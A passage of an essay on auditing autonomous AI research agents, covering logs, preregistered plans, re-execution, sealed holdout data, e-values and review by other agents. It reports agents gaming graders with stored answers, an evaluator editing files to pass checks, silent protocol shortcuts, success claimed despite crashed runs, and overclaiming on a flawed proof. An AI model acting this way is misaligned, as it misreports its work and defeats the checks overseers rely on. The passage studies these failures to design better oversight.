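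A log sometimes reveals a flaw because it records the order of events. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported that no model could exceed 85% accuracy at detecting slips in artificial data. Its log showed that an earlier version of the data, with larger slips, had allowed 100% accuracy. The limit came from how the agent had made the data, and nothing in the final version of the experiment indicated the earlier result.

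Even complete code can mislead someone who doesn't check which parts ran. In a task on correcting errors in quantum computers, an agent submitted a program that contained a real search for the best solution. The program ran the search only if someone changed a setting, which the grader never did. Otherwise, it printed a stored answer.

### What to record at each decision

A raw log of a long investigation can exceed four million characters, and the reason for a choice may be scattered across it or missing. A short entry at each decision would make the log much easier to audit. Suppose that the agent comparing learning-rate schedules has just decided to stop after one run of each:

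| Entry | What the agent might record | Flaw it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered | one run each; three runs each; rerun only the old schedule | a better option that the agent rejected |
| Reason for the choice | three runs would take six hours | a reason that does not hold up, such as a time limit that did not exist |
| Results already seen | new schedule 3.28, old schedule 3.30 | stopping as soon as the result looked good |
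| Departure from the plan | the plan specified three runs each | an unannounced change of method |

The third entry matters most for selective reporting, because the same decision can be sound if the agent makes it before seeing a result and biased if it makes it afterward. It is also the easiest to make reliable, because the harness handles every tool output and can automatically record what the agent had seen and when. For some of the tasks, Fei and colleagues' judge had a file like this, which listed every submission the agent had made to the scoring program and the score it received. Someone with that file can count how many scores the agent had seen before it settled on a method.

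Only the agent can supply the options and the reasons, but it may not do so when asked. GLM-5.2 had to fill in two fields, one on the weakest point of its study and one on what would change its conclusion, and it submitted both still containing the words "To be filled in Stage F". A harness can reject blank fields and placeholders, but it cannot easily distinguish a plausible answer from one the agent reached by examining its study.

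### Plans fixed in advance

An agent can depart from its plan without leaving any sign in the report. Readers can detect the change if the plan was saved beforehand in a form the agent cannot alter.

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of more than 50 agents, running on models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that carried out three psychology studies of visual memory, mental rotation and mental imagery. People chose the available tasks and launched the data collection. Before the system received any data, one agent had to write a plan stating the hypotheses, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the analyses.

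The plans reveal several things that the finished papers alone might not. The first study registered five hypotheses, and only two received even partial support. Wehr and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that built the system, take this as evidence that the system does not skew its results towards its expectations. It is reasonable evidence against a strong bias, although a hypothesis can also go unconfirmed because it was poor.

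In the third study, expert reviewers noticed that the paper gave a registered threshold of 70% but an applied one of 65%. The change may have been harmless, but the log should show whether the agents saw the results at 70% before they settled on 65%.

The sample sizes changed more. The planned sample was 120 participants for the second study and 566 for the third, but both reused the data from the first study, which had 277 usable participants. The third study therefore had about half its planned sample, which makes its standard errors roughly 43% larger. It reported negligible relationships between the abilities it measured, and a smaller sample makes such a finding less convincing.

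The data for the second and third studies already existed when the agents planned them, so the date on a plan cannot show that the agents had not yet looked at the data. Showing this requires either a harness that withheld the data during planning or a log of when an agent first opened the file.

It also matters who keeps the plan. Wehr and colleagues put theirs in the project's GitHub repository, and whoever controls a repository can usually rewrite its history. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a study of AI agent reliability, dated its plan the same way and acknowledges that this is weaker than using an outside registry. It discloses that some experiments ran fewer trials than planned and that it reported one hypothesis using a statistic chosen after an unexpected result. Readers can therefore give that hypothesis less weight.

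A plan can be useful even if researchers depart from it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a template for researchers who run experiments on agents, allows departures if the researchers disclose and justify them. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) includes a table that lists each planned analysis beside any recorded departure. Its plan contains a formula with the wrong sign, which the researchers corrected in the paper but left unchanged in the plan. An autonomous agent could keep the same kind of table, as long as the harness locks the original plan.

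### Missing alternatives and unreliable reasons

A log cannot contain an option that the agent never thought of. Fei and colleagues write of agents that consider only a narrow range of hypotheses that "nothing can flag what was never written down". Their labels suggest that such an absence is hard to establish. The judge was confident in 184 runs that the agent had locked itself into a narrow range of hypotheses. It raised the possibility with reservations in another 309, the highest number of qualified verdicts for any pattern. The second highest was for reviews that lacked a critical perspective, which is also a failure to do something. Logs from other agents that worked on the same question can supply some of the missing alternatives, as they do for the m-value, but not one that all the agents overlooked.

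The reasons an agent records in its log may be wrong. GLM-5.2 tried to use a strong image-restoration model, but the program hung. The agent attributed this to an incompatibility with the graphics processor and switched to weaker models. Elsewhere in the same log, it had correctly explained that the processor had jammed because the agent had killed earlier jobs. An auditor who read only the reason given for the switch would get the cause wrong.

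A log can also omit the reason for an agent's choice. Claude Opus 4.1 never wrote that it recognised Haklay and colleagues' circuit, and Zhang and Li's agents mostly didn't mention the evidence against an answer they kept. These 2026 studies show that such omissions happen, but they don't give a general rate because neither was designed to measure how faithfully written reasoning reflects what drives a model's choices.

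Written reasoning is still useful evidence, because Kaynar and colleagues' results suggest that agents do some of their checking there. An admission in a log, such as the agent's statement that its baseline was broken, deserves more trust than a justification, because it counts against the conclusion the agent went on to report. The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

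Luo and colleagues' first test shows how to check an agent's reason without trusting its own account. They asked Agent Laboratory to justify its choice of datasets by their characteristics, but it kept choosing the first four on a list that they reshuffled every time, which no characteristic of the datasets can explain. They could see that position in the list influenced the choice only because they repeated the decision with the order changed. If a log preserves what the agent had in front of it, researchers can also repeat a decision from the middle of a long investigation with one detail changed.

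## Re-running the work and other checks the agent does not control

A log shows how an agent produced its numbers, but an auditor who only reads the log has to accept those numbers. Outside checks, which the investigating agent neither performs nor can alter, can produce new ones. They can also keep data from the agent, control how evidence accumulates or hold back a report, but all of them miss some flaws.

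| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Flaws that pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | the code, the data and the reported numbers | a second set of numbers to compare with the first | any fault that recurs on every run |
| Sealed data | a result the agent proposes | its score on data the agent has never seen | faults that the sealed data share with the visible data |
| Sequential evidence | a statistic from each test in a series | a running total and a decision | miscalculated tests and tests of the wrong thing |
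| Gate on the report | the report and a list of recorded flaws | release or rejection | flaws that nobody recorded |

### Repeating an agent's experiment

Someone can re-run an investigation by running the agent's own code again or by following the written instructions from scratch. These can give different results when the code doesn't do what the report describes.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a group of agents that evaluates interpretability research. One agent repeats the experiments without access to the report, so it can't copy the expected numbers, and another compares the results. Others check whether the code matches the plan and whether the finding holds for a new model or new data.

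In one project, an agent studied how a language model predicts acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66. MechEvalAgent followed the instructions and got 0.72. The original code used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. Running that code unchanged would have given 0.66 again.

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects, 20 by agents and 10 by human researchers. Human experts filled in the same yes-or-no checklists and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 more, including the 20-example shortcut. One of the 20 it missed was a score of +0.13 that a report presented as an average over several tasks but that came from translation alone.

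The system agreed with the experts on more than 80% of judgements. Versions that could not run code, or that saw only the report, agreed on about 45%. That is worse than flipping a coin on yes-or-no questions, partly because these versions marked too many items as failures.

The 51 extra failures probably include some false alarms. MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times and failed an item if it failed in any of the three runs, whereas one expert looked at each project once. The experts rated the system's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they also co-wrote the paper.

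In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. Re-running the work is an outside check only if whoever does it must leave the evidence unchanged.

### Repeating published physics

Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, applied re-execution to research done by people. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 each read one of 111 published papers that relied on Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. Each agent repeated its paper's calculations from scratch in roughly two to four hours and compared the results with the published ones. Of 571 numerical claims, the agents reproduced 75.8% to within 5% of the published value.

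Huang had asked the agents only to reproduce the papers, but they raised substantive concerns about the methods of 47 papers (42%). Of the 88 concerns, 22 arose after a calculation failed, 49 when a successful calculation disagreed with the paper, 14 after a cross-check, and only three while the agent was reading. In one case, the agent calculated that a gap between energy levels in tungsten disulfide was 429 millielectronvolts, while the paper gave 571. The agent had reproduced the paper's value for a similar material to within 2%, which made a fault in its method less likely, and the measured gap is 400 to 410.

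Huang concludes that criticism of this kind depends on running calculations. Huang acknowledges that, for published papers, this is partly a selection effect, because reviewers have already removed many of the errors that reading can reveal. The agents were also not told to criticise what they read. In a follow-up on one paper about very small transistors, Huang told an agent to list its concerns before using any tools, and it listed 14. That agent could also draw on a working reproduction of the paper, but the result suggests that an agent can find much more by reading when it is looking for problems.

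### Unannounced changes to the experiment

An agent that repeats an experiment can take the same shortcuts as one that designs it. When a program runs out of memory, processing fewer examples at a time is a fairly harmless fix. An agent can also remove the error by shrinking the images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64, cutting the training data or deleting connections from the model, but it is then running a different experiment.

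Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, give these as examples of what an agent may do, without counting how often each occurred. Their framework, ABE-Ralph, guides an agent through reproducing a machine-learning paper. A contract states which datasets, baselines and model parts the experiment needs and what results to expect. Three layers of verification then compare the run with the contract:

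- The quantitative layer checks that the new method beats the baseline, as it did in the paper, and that its score is close to the published one.
- The semantic layer uses a language model to judge whether the results support the paper's claims.
- The structural layer searches the code for the required parts of the method.

Across 30 runs, each on a different paper, 93% executed robustly, but only 13 (43.3%) passed without a shortcut. The other 17 had at least one shortcut, and many had several.

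| Problem | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | only 4 of 12 planned conditions ran |
| Silent change of protocol | 6 | the agent trained a summarising model from scratch instead of starting from the pretrained one |
| Missing or replaced method | 5 | the agent queued the baselines but never ran them |
| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | a cut-down network beat the full one when data were scarce |
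| Wrong labels in the results file | 2 | "acc" in place of "accuracy" |

Five of the 17 runs in the 56.7% were fairly minor cases, with only missing results or wrong labels. The other 12, or 40% of all runs, changed the method or protocol or reversed the paper's conclusion. In the worst, which involved an algorithm for training agents by trial and error, all nine attempts at tasks with continuous movement crashed. The report still claimed success on such tasks, based on a simple game with only discrete moves.

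Some of the missing work may have been impossible. The only contract Yu and colleagues print in full allows 18 hours on a laptop's graphics processor and calls for a reproduction at reduced scale. An agent that cannot finish under such limits does nothing wrong if it reports what it left out.

The layers are also weaker in the published pseudocode than in the description. In the pseudocode, the quantitative layer checks that the results file has entries for the right datasets and method, but doesn't check their values. The structural layer checks that a required part appears in the code, but not that it runs. An agent could therefore pass by including the full method and disabling it. The counts in the table come from the framework's own verdicts, so they share these weaknesses.

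### Why a faithful re-run repeats a method artefact

A reported number depends on three things:

R = f(D, C, r)

where D is the data, C is the code and r stands for the random numbers used along the way. A faithful re-run keeps D and C and changes at most r. If the new R differs greatly from the old one, the agent may have invented its number or got it by luck. But a fault in D or C affects both runs equally. The faulty parser, for example, would give model B 63% every time.

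In a real case from Huang's follow-up, the agent calculated three vibration frequencies for a single layer of arsenic atoms, drew a straight line through them and extended it to zero, where it gave −22 in the standard units. Physicists use negative values to mark vibrations that would make a material unstable, so the result looked like a discovery. But theory predicts that the frequencies follow a curve near zero, so a straight line fitted to them misses the curve's starting point.

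Fitting a straight line to the curve y = x² shows the effect. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the curve's values are 1, 4 and 9, and the best-fitting line is y = 4x − 10/3. At x = 0 the line gives about −3.3 when the curve's value is 0, and anyone who repeats the fit will get the same wrong value.

The agent had run real calculations, and its arithmetic was correct. A workshop reviewer found the error by reading the manuscript. Re-running the calculations would have exposed it only if someone had also changed the analysis, for instance by fitting a curve. A change like that is closer to a control than to a re-run.

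### Data the agent never sees

Re-running an agent's chosen analysis also doesn't show that the agent picked it as the best of 100 attempts. A holdout set can show this if the agent uses it only once, because a result that looked good by chance will usually look worse on new data. If the agent sees the score, revises its work and submits again, it starts to fit its work to the holdout set too.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how quickly this happens. They generated 10,000 variables of pure noise and labelled each record +1 or −1 at random, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. The training and holdout sets had 10,000 records each. Their simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation (0.01). The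 500 strongest of these then voted on each label. This classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate, even on the holdout set.

A short calculation explains the 63%. By chance, about 32% of noise variables pass the threshold in the training set, and about 16% of those also pass it in the holdout set in the same direction. That leaves roughly 500 of the 10,000. Their average correlation with the label in the holdout set is about 0.015, so together they push the vote towards the right answer by 500 × 0.015, or about 7.6. The random spread of the vote is √500, or about 22. A normal variable with mean 7.6 and standard deviation 22 is positive 63% of the time. Each variable contributes little, but the contributions add up because the analyst used the holdout set to choose all of them.

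Dwork and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For each result that the analyst submits, it does the following:

1. It calculates the result on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training value, which the analyst already knows.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
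4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The protection comes from how little the analyst learns. A related algorithm in the same paper only answers yes or no, so its protection can be measured by counting the possible sequences of answers. If an agent asks 100 times whether a result has overfitted, and the system shuts down after the third yes, there are at most 166,751 possible sequences. Without a limit there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

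Each sequence leads the agent to one next analysis, so the agent could have listed every possible analysis before anyone opened the holdout set. With 10,000 sealed records, an analysis fixed in advance has at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring more than 3.3 points away from its true accuracy. The chance that any of the 166,751 possible analyses does so is at most 166,751 times as large, or about 1 in 6,000. With 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, the same calculation gives an upper limit above 1, which offers no protection.

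Thresholdout sometimes returns a number, which could reveal more about the holdout set than a yes or no would. It adds noise so that changing any one record barely alters the probability of each answer, a property called differential privacy. This prevents the agent from working out which chance patterns in the holdout set favour its idea.

In the noise experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting and reported an accuracy within about four points of the truth. When 20 of the variables carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. But with the constants in the proof, the formal guarantee requires about 11 million sealed records to answer 100 questions to within five points, with 95% confidence and a budget of two. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and ran their experiment with settings that the proof does not cover.

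This check would suit systems like the two AI scientists whose selection step had access to test scores. The harness would hold the test set on another machine, accept the agent's program and return Thresholdout's output. The check would not help if the faulty thermometer had also produced the sealed readings.

### Evidence that survives early stopping

Sealed data eventually run out, and some investigations collect new data as they go. If an agent tests its hypothesis after each batch and stops as soon as a p-value falls below 0.05, it will get far more than 5% false positives. Using e-values instead of p-values avoids these extra false positives.

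An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis (that there is no effect) is true. It works like the payout on a one-pound bet against the null. If the null is true, the gambler should expect to get back no more than the pound. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the null.

The agent bets its winnings from each test on the next one, so the e-values multiply. If three tests give e-values of 4, 2 and 3, the running product goes from 4 to 8 to 24. At the 5% level, the agent may reject the null once the product reaches 1/0.05 = 20, so it can reject after the third test.

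This rule holds no matter when the agent stops, because nobody can make a fair game profitable by choosing when to leave. Suppose the null is true and the total had more than a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. A gambler who left at that moment would then get back more than 20 × 1/20 = 1 pound on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, even if the agent checks the total after every test.

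The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Each bet must be fair given everything the agent has already seen. The agent can use earlier results to choose its next test, but it can't look at the data for that test first.
- If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of each separate test must be true as well.
- Every test must count. An agent that leaves out the tests with e-values below 1 is keeping its winnings and hiding its losses.
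- The decision to stop can depend only on results the agent already has.

Reusing data breaks the first assumption. One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is e = 0.5/√p, which has an expected value of 1 when p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent ran one test ten times on the same data and multiplied the resulting e-values. The repeats would add no information, but the product would reach 20 whenever p was below about 0.137, so the agent would reject a true null about 14% of the time.

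### How POPPER applies e-values to agents

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system of agents that uses e-values. One agent designs each test from the names and descriptions of the available data, without access to the data themselves. A language model then scores the tests for relevance to the main hypothesis and discards those with low scores. Another agent writes and runs the code for each remaining test and returns a p-value. The system converts the p-value to an e-value, multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests, and continues until the product reaches the threshold or the tests run out.

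In one example, POPPER examined whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system.

| Round | What the agent tested | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | physical interactions between the proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | correlated gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | genetic variants that affect ZAP70's activity | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
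| 4 | rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The third test produced no p-value. The paper's final total is correct only if POPPER counted that test as p = 1, which halved the evidence. This is sensible, because an agent could otherwise avoid a bad result by letting the test fail. Converting p-values also makes 20 harder to reach, since a single test on its own would need a p-value of 0.000625 or less, not 0.05.

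POPPER's evaluation used a 10% error rate, which gives a threshold of 10. To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets as a negative control and counted how often the system still marked a hypothesis as confirmed. They used one set of hypotheses from published research in several fields and two sets about genes. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet unless the table lists another model.

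| Version | False positives, published hypotheses | False positives, interleukin-2 genes | False positives, interferon-gamma genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| No relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| Full system on Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% | 78.0% | not reported |

Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, requires independent tests and a number of tests fixed in advance. E-values kept the error rate close to 10%, which Fisher's method did not, and the full system still confirmed 58 to 64% of the true hypotheses. But the system in the last row used the same e-values and had a false positive rate of up to 78%. E-values limit errors only if the agent supplies valid p-values from relevant tests, and the weaker model evidently did not.

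Shuffled data can't reveal every broken assumption. ZAP70 and interleukin-2 are both active in T cells, so their activity could be correlated across tissues even if neither regulated the other. The second test in the example may therefore reject its own null hypothesis when the main null hypothesis is true. Shuffling the columns removes the correlation, so the error rates above don't include these mistakes. The guarantee also requires the model's training to be independent of the data. Several of the gene datasets are well-known public resources, and a model trained on text about them could use that training to choose tests likely to succeed.

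Huang and colleagues found that POPPER's failures most often came from misinterpreted p-values (35.9%) and ineffective tests (28.1%). In another 17.2%, the test did not follow from the hypothesis. Invented results accounted for under 1%.

### A gate on the report

None of these checks forces an agent to act on the results. The agent that diagnosed its own broken baseline, for example, left its headline claim in the abstract. With a gate, the harness would hold back the report until someone had dealt with the flaw.

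Such a gate could work from a list of flaws recorded by the agent or by any outside check. For each flaw, the agent would have to either fix it and supply a new result or change the affected claim, and adding a paragraph of criticism at the end would not be enough.

*Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a registry stores each claim with links to its evidence and a label for how well tested it is. A check can allow, downgrade or block a claim. The agents that write the paper have to work from the registry instead of whichever story sounds best after the latest experiment.

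Direct tests of such a rule are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from ABE-Ralph, which lets the agent revise its work after an audit. Yu and colleagues gave Claude Code the same requirements as ABE-Ralph, but only as text in its prompt. Claude Code scored 51.0 out of 100 on a measure combining reliability, rigour and completeness, compared with 58.8 for ABE-Ralph. In a separate experiment, ABE-Ralph's average score was 44.2. It fell by 5.5 points when the instructions for the semantic audit were removed, by 1.6 without the structural ones and by 0.7 without the quantitative ones.

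These results suggest that enforcing requirements helps more than stating them. But neither experiment counted how many unsupported claims reached the final report, and the second removed instructions from a prompt rather than a rule the agent could not bypass. The 17 runs with shortcuts also took place inside ABE-Ralph, so its checks exposed many problems without preventing them.

A gate can't act on a flaw that nobody has recorded. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to review a mathematical proof with one defective step. The agents that approved the proof restated the step in its correct form without noting the change, and stated that every step had a justification, when the defective one had none. They may have recalled the standard argument instead of checking the one in front of them. Their list of flaws would have been empty,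 so the gate would have let the report through.

The main objection to gates is that a visible check becomes a target. An agent that knows a recorded flaw will block its report has a reason to record fewer flaws, or to describe them as minor. Training could strengthen this tendency if it rewards reports that pass. Even without training, an agent that revises until it passes will sometimes find a version that satisfies the rule without fixing the problem.

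In ABE-Ralph's procedure, a model compares the results with the conditions for success after each revision, and the revisions end if it declares the hypotheses supported. This may be acceptable when the aim is to reproduce a sound paper, but for a new hypothesis it would mean repeating the experiment until it gave the desired answer.

Rules about form are especially easy to satisfy. Fei and colleagues screened the judge's analyses with a program that normally required at least 16,000 characters and reported exactly which rules a rejected analysis had broken. The instructions also required a concrete detail for each issue, such as a number or file name. Such rules can discourage vague analyses, but a judge can meet them by writing at length about a problem that doesn't exist.

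Dwork and colleagues' work suggests a partial answer, which is to limit how much the agent learns from each rejection and how often it can try again. But an agent needs to know what is wrong to fix it. A harness could give full details of the flaws on the list but keep other checks hidden, such as a re-run on sealed data for a random sample of reports. Developers who train agents against the gate would also have to penalise flaws found by the hidden check more heavily than flaws the agent recorded itself, because otherwise the agent would do best by leaving its list empty.

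## Review by other agents

Developers can have a separate agent look for flaws that the investigating agent misses or leaves out of its report. How much this helps depends on what the reviewer can see, whether anyone has to act on its findings, and how often it misses the same flaws as the investigator.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the reviewer usually sees | Can it force a change? |
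|---|---|---|
| Critic within the team | the team's working files, or summaries of them | only if the harness makes the team act on its criticism |
| Independent reviewer | the report alone, or the report, log and run files | rarely, since it usually returns comments or a score |
| Panel | the report | yes, if its scores decide whether the report is accepted |
| Debate | the other agents' answers and arguments | no, each agent decides whether to revise, but a final vote can overrule it |

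*ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a team of agents that writes research papers. One critic judges whether the paper is good enough for a leading conference. Another agent compares the paper with the code, and the writing agent then corrects the method section. This removes false descriptions, but if the code uses a shortcut that makes the experiment unsound, the corrected paper only describes that shortcut accurately.

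*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) combines a critic inside the team with audit agents outside it. The audit agents can open every query, result and version of the code, and can rerun an analysis, but a scientist decides what to do about their findings. In one project, the audit agents found that the system had used test data while developing a model. The researchers identified the round where this happened, went back to an earlier checkpoint, tightened the system's access and repeated the work.

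Queen and colleagues inserted errors into the claims in such records, and an audit agent detected them with an F1 score of 96.5%, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct. But an altered claim contradicts the rest of the record, so it is easier to find than a flaw that runs through the code, log and report. In a second test, people who could question an audit agent reported inserted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and code. The first group had an assistant and could access the full log through it, so the test does not show which mattered.

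### When two reviewers miss the same flaw

Suppose two reviewers each miss a flaw with probability q. Let X be 1 if the first reviewer misses it and 0 otherwise, and define Y the same way for the second. The chance that both miss it is the average of XY, which equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and each of these is √(q(1 − q)). Therefore

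P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two reviewers each have a 40% chance of missing a flaw (q = 0.4), the chance that both miss it is 16% if their misses are independent and 30% if the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.6. At ρ = 1 it is 40%, because the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

When reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, the share that they both miss rises by a larger factor if the reviewers are good. Two reviewers that each miss 8% of flaws would both miss about 0.6% if their misses were independent. If their misses were correlated at ρ = 0.6, they would both miss 5%, eight times as many.

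A similar formula applies to a panel of n judges that vote:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent votes whose average would be as noisy as the panel's. As the panel grows, the number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.4 no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent votes. The formula describes only the noise in the vote and does not predict how often the panel will be right.

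Voting is also a questionable way to find flaws, because two reviewers who overlook an error can outvote the one who found it. Acting on any single alarm avoids this but produces more false alarms. If three independent reviewers each flagged 30% of sound papers, the rate for Luo and colleagues' auditor, 66% of sound papers would receive at least one flag.

### How often models make the same mistakes

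Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

Recent models still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in 400 pairs. The models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, close to the 7.4 times that the formula for two reviewers gives at an error rate of q = 0.08.

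Mistakes in the reference answers could account for a good part of that correlation. Suppose 4% of the reference answers were wrong, and three judges each erred independently on another 4% of pairs. All three would usually be marked wrong where the reference was wrong, and their errors would appear correlated at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation for a panel of smaller open models. But those models were right only about 63% of the time, so a few bad labels made up a much smaller share of their errors.

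Using a reviewer from another developer is a common way to seek independence, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Among the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, and pairs of Gemini models had 0.40. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where judges checked product data, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If two reviewers each miss 40% of flaws, that difference would reduce the share of flaws that both miss from 29% to 24%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with a different kind of judge, although disagreement among the human raters may explain some of these errors.

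Mixing strong and weak models made a bigger difference. Errors by the strongest models had a correlation of only 0.07 with errors by the small open models. A panel of six strong and five small models was worth 3.8 independent votes, compared with 1.9 for the six strong ones alone. But weak judges can lower accuracy. On the 400 pairs, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

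Adding more models to a panel improves its judgments little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how one sentence related to another, such as whether the first implied or contradicted the second. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

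The best single judge roughly matched the panel on this dataset and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, the best judge varied by dataset (Qwen3-32B on one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another), and identifying it required the correct answers. A panel can still be a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which judge to trust. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

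### Judges that favor models like themselves

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used nine models as judges to mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. They also gave the models multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its mistakes resembled each judge's.

Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. With that control, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

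Kim and colleagues point out that a judge relying on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, even if it has no bias toward the model that gave it. Similarly, a reviewer that shares an investigator's false belief about a method will approve the method. Both studies also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so this problem may grow as agents improve.

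### Debate against one model with the same compute

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. This uses much more computation than a single answer, so a fair comparison gives one model the same amount. Usually the model answers many times independently, and its most common answer is used.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) ran this comparison with 23 small models. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of the four tasks. The advantage disappeared when debate was compared with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model, which used the same amount of computation. On one task, the vote won by 2.3 points. Debate did correct some mistakes. Teams that mixed different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams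 of identical models.

*PACE* (2026) summarises Tran and Kiela's comparison of debate between agents with a single agent on questions that require several steps of reasoning. Debate scored 7.7 points higher when the systems had only 100 tokens (pieces of words) for thinking, but that limit cut off their reasoning. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 2.3 to 3.5 points higher.

Debate scored higher than repeated answers in two other comparisons. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports 70.0% for debate and 68.7% for repeated answers on a set of difficult questions. A system that combined the answers of five different models reached 71.4%, which may reflect the mix of models more than the exchange between them. In *MADIAVE* (2025), two GPT-4o agents debating for five rounds identified 87.9% of product attributes correctly, compared with 86.7% for a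 majority vote among ten independent answers. Debate with five agents and two rounds scored 86.2%. All three setups used ten calls, but agents in a debate also read earlier messages, so their calls can use more tokens.

The differences are small in both directions, and all of these tasks had short answers that could be counted or compared. Debating an investigation with a flawed method is different because every agent may be arguing from the same faulty data. The debaters in these experiments had no log to inspect and could not run a new control.

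### Criticism of real papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) is the most detailed comparison of AI and human reviewers. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers were agents that could open the manuscript, its supplements and, for 74% of papers, the code.

The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2 made more factual mistakes but raised fewer trivial points. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in the human reviews, and 82% of these were correct.

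The AI reviewers repeated one another more than people did. When the researchers paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each criticism from another, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews were limited to five criticisms each, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. If two reviewers with four criticisms each agreed on everything, 4 of the 16 pairs (25%) would match. With nine criticisms each, 9 of the 81 pairs (11%) would match.

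Coverage, the share of human criticisms that AI reviewers also raise, is a more useful measure. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the human criticisms on average, and three together raised 46%. Three reviewers with the same average would have raised about 61% if their criticisms had been independent. The three discussed most of the same parts of each paper as the human reviewers, but often found different faults there. They made most of their incorrect criticisms because they were unfamiliar with a subfield's methods, lost track of material across long files, or exaggerated minor issues.

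### The papers at Agents4Science

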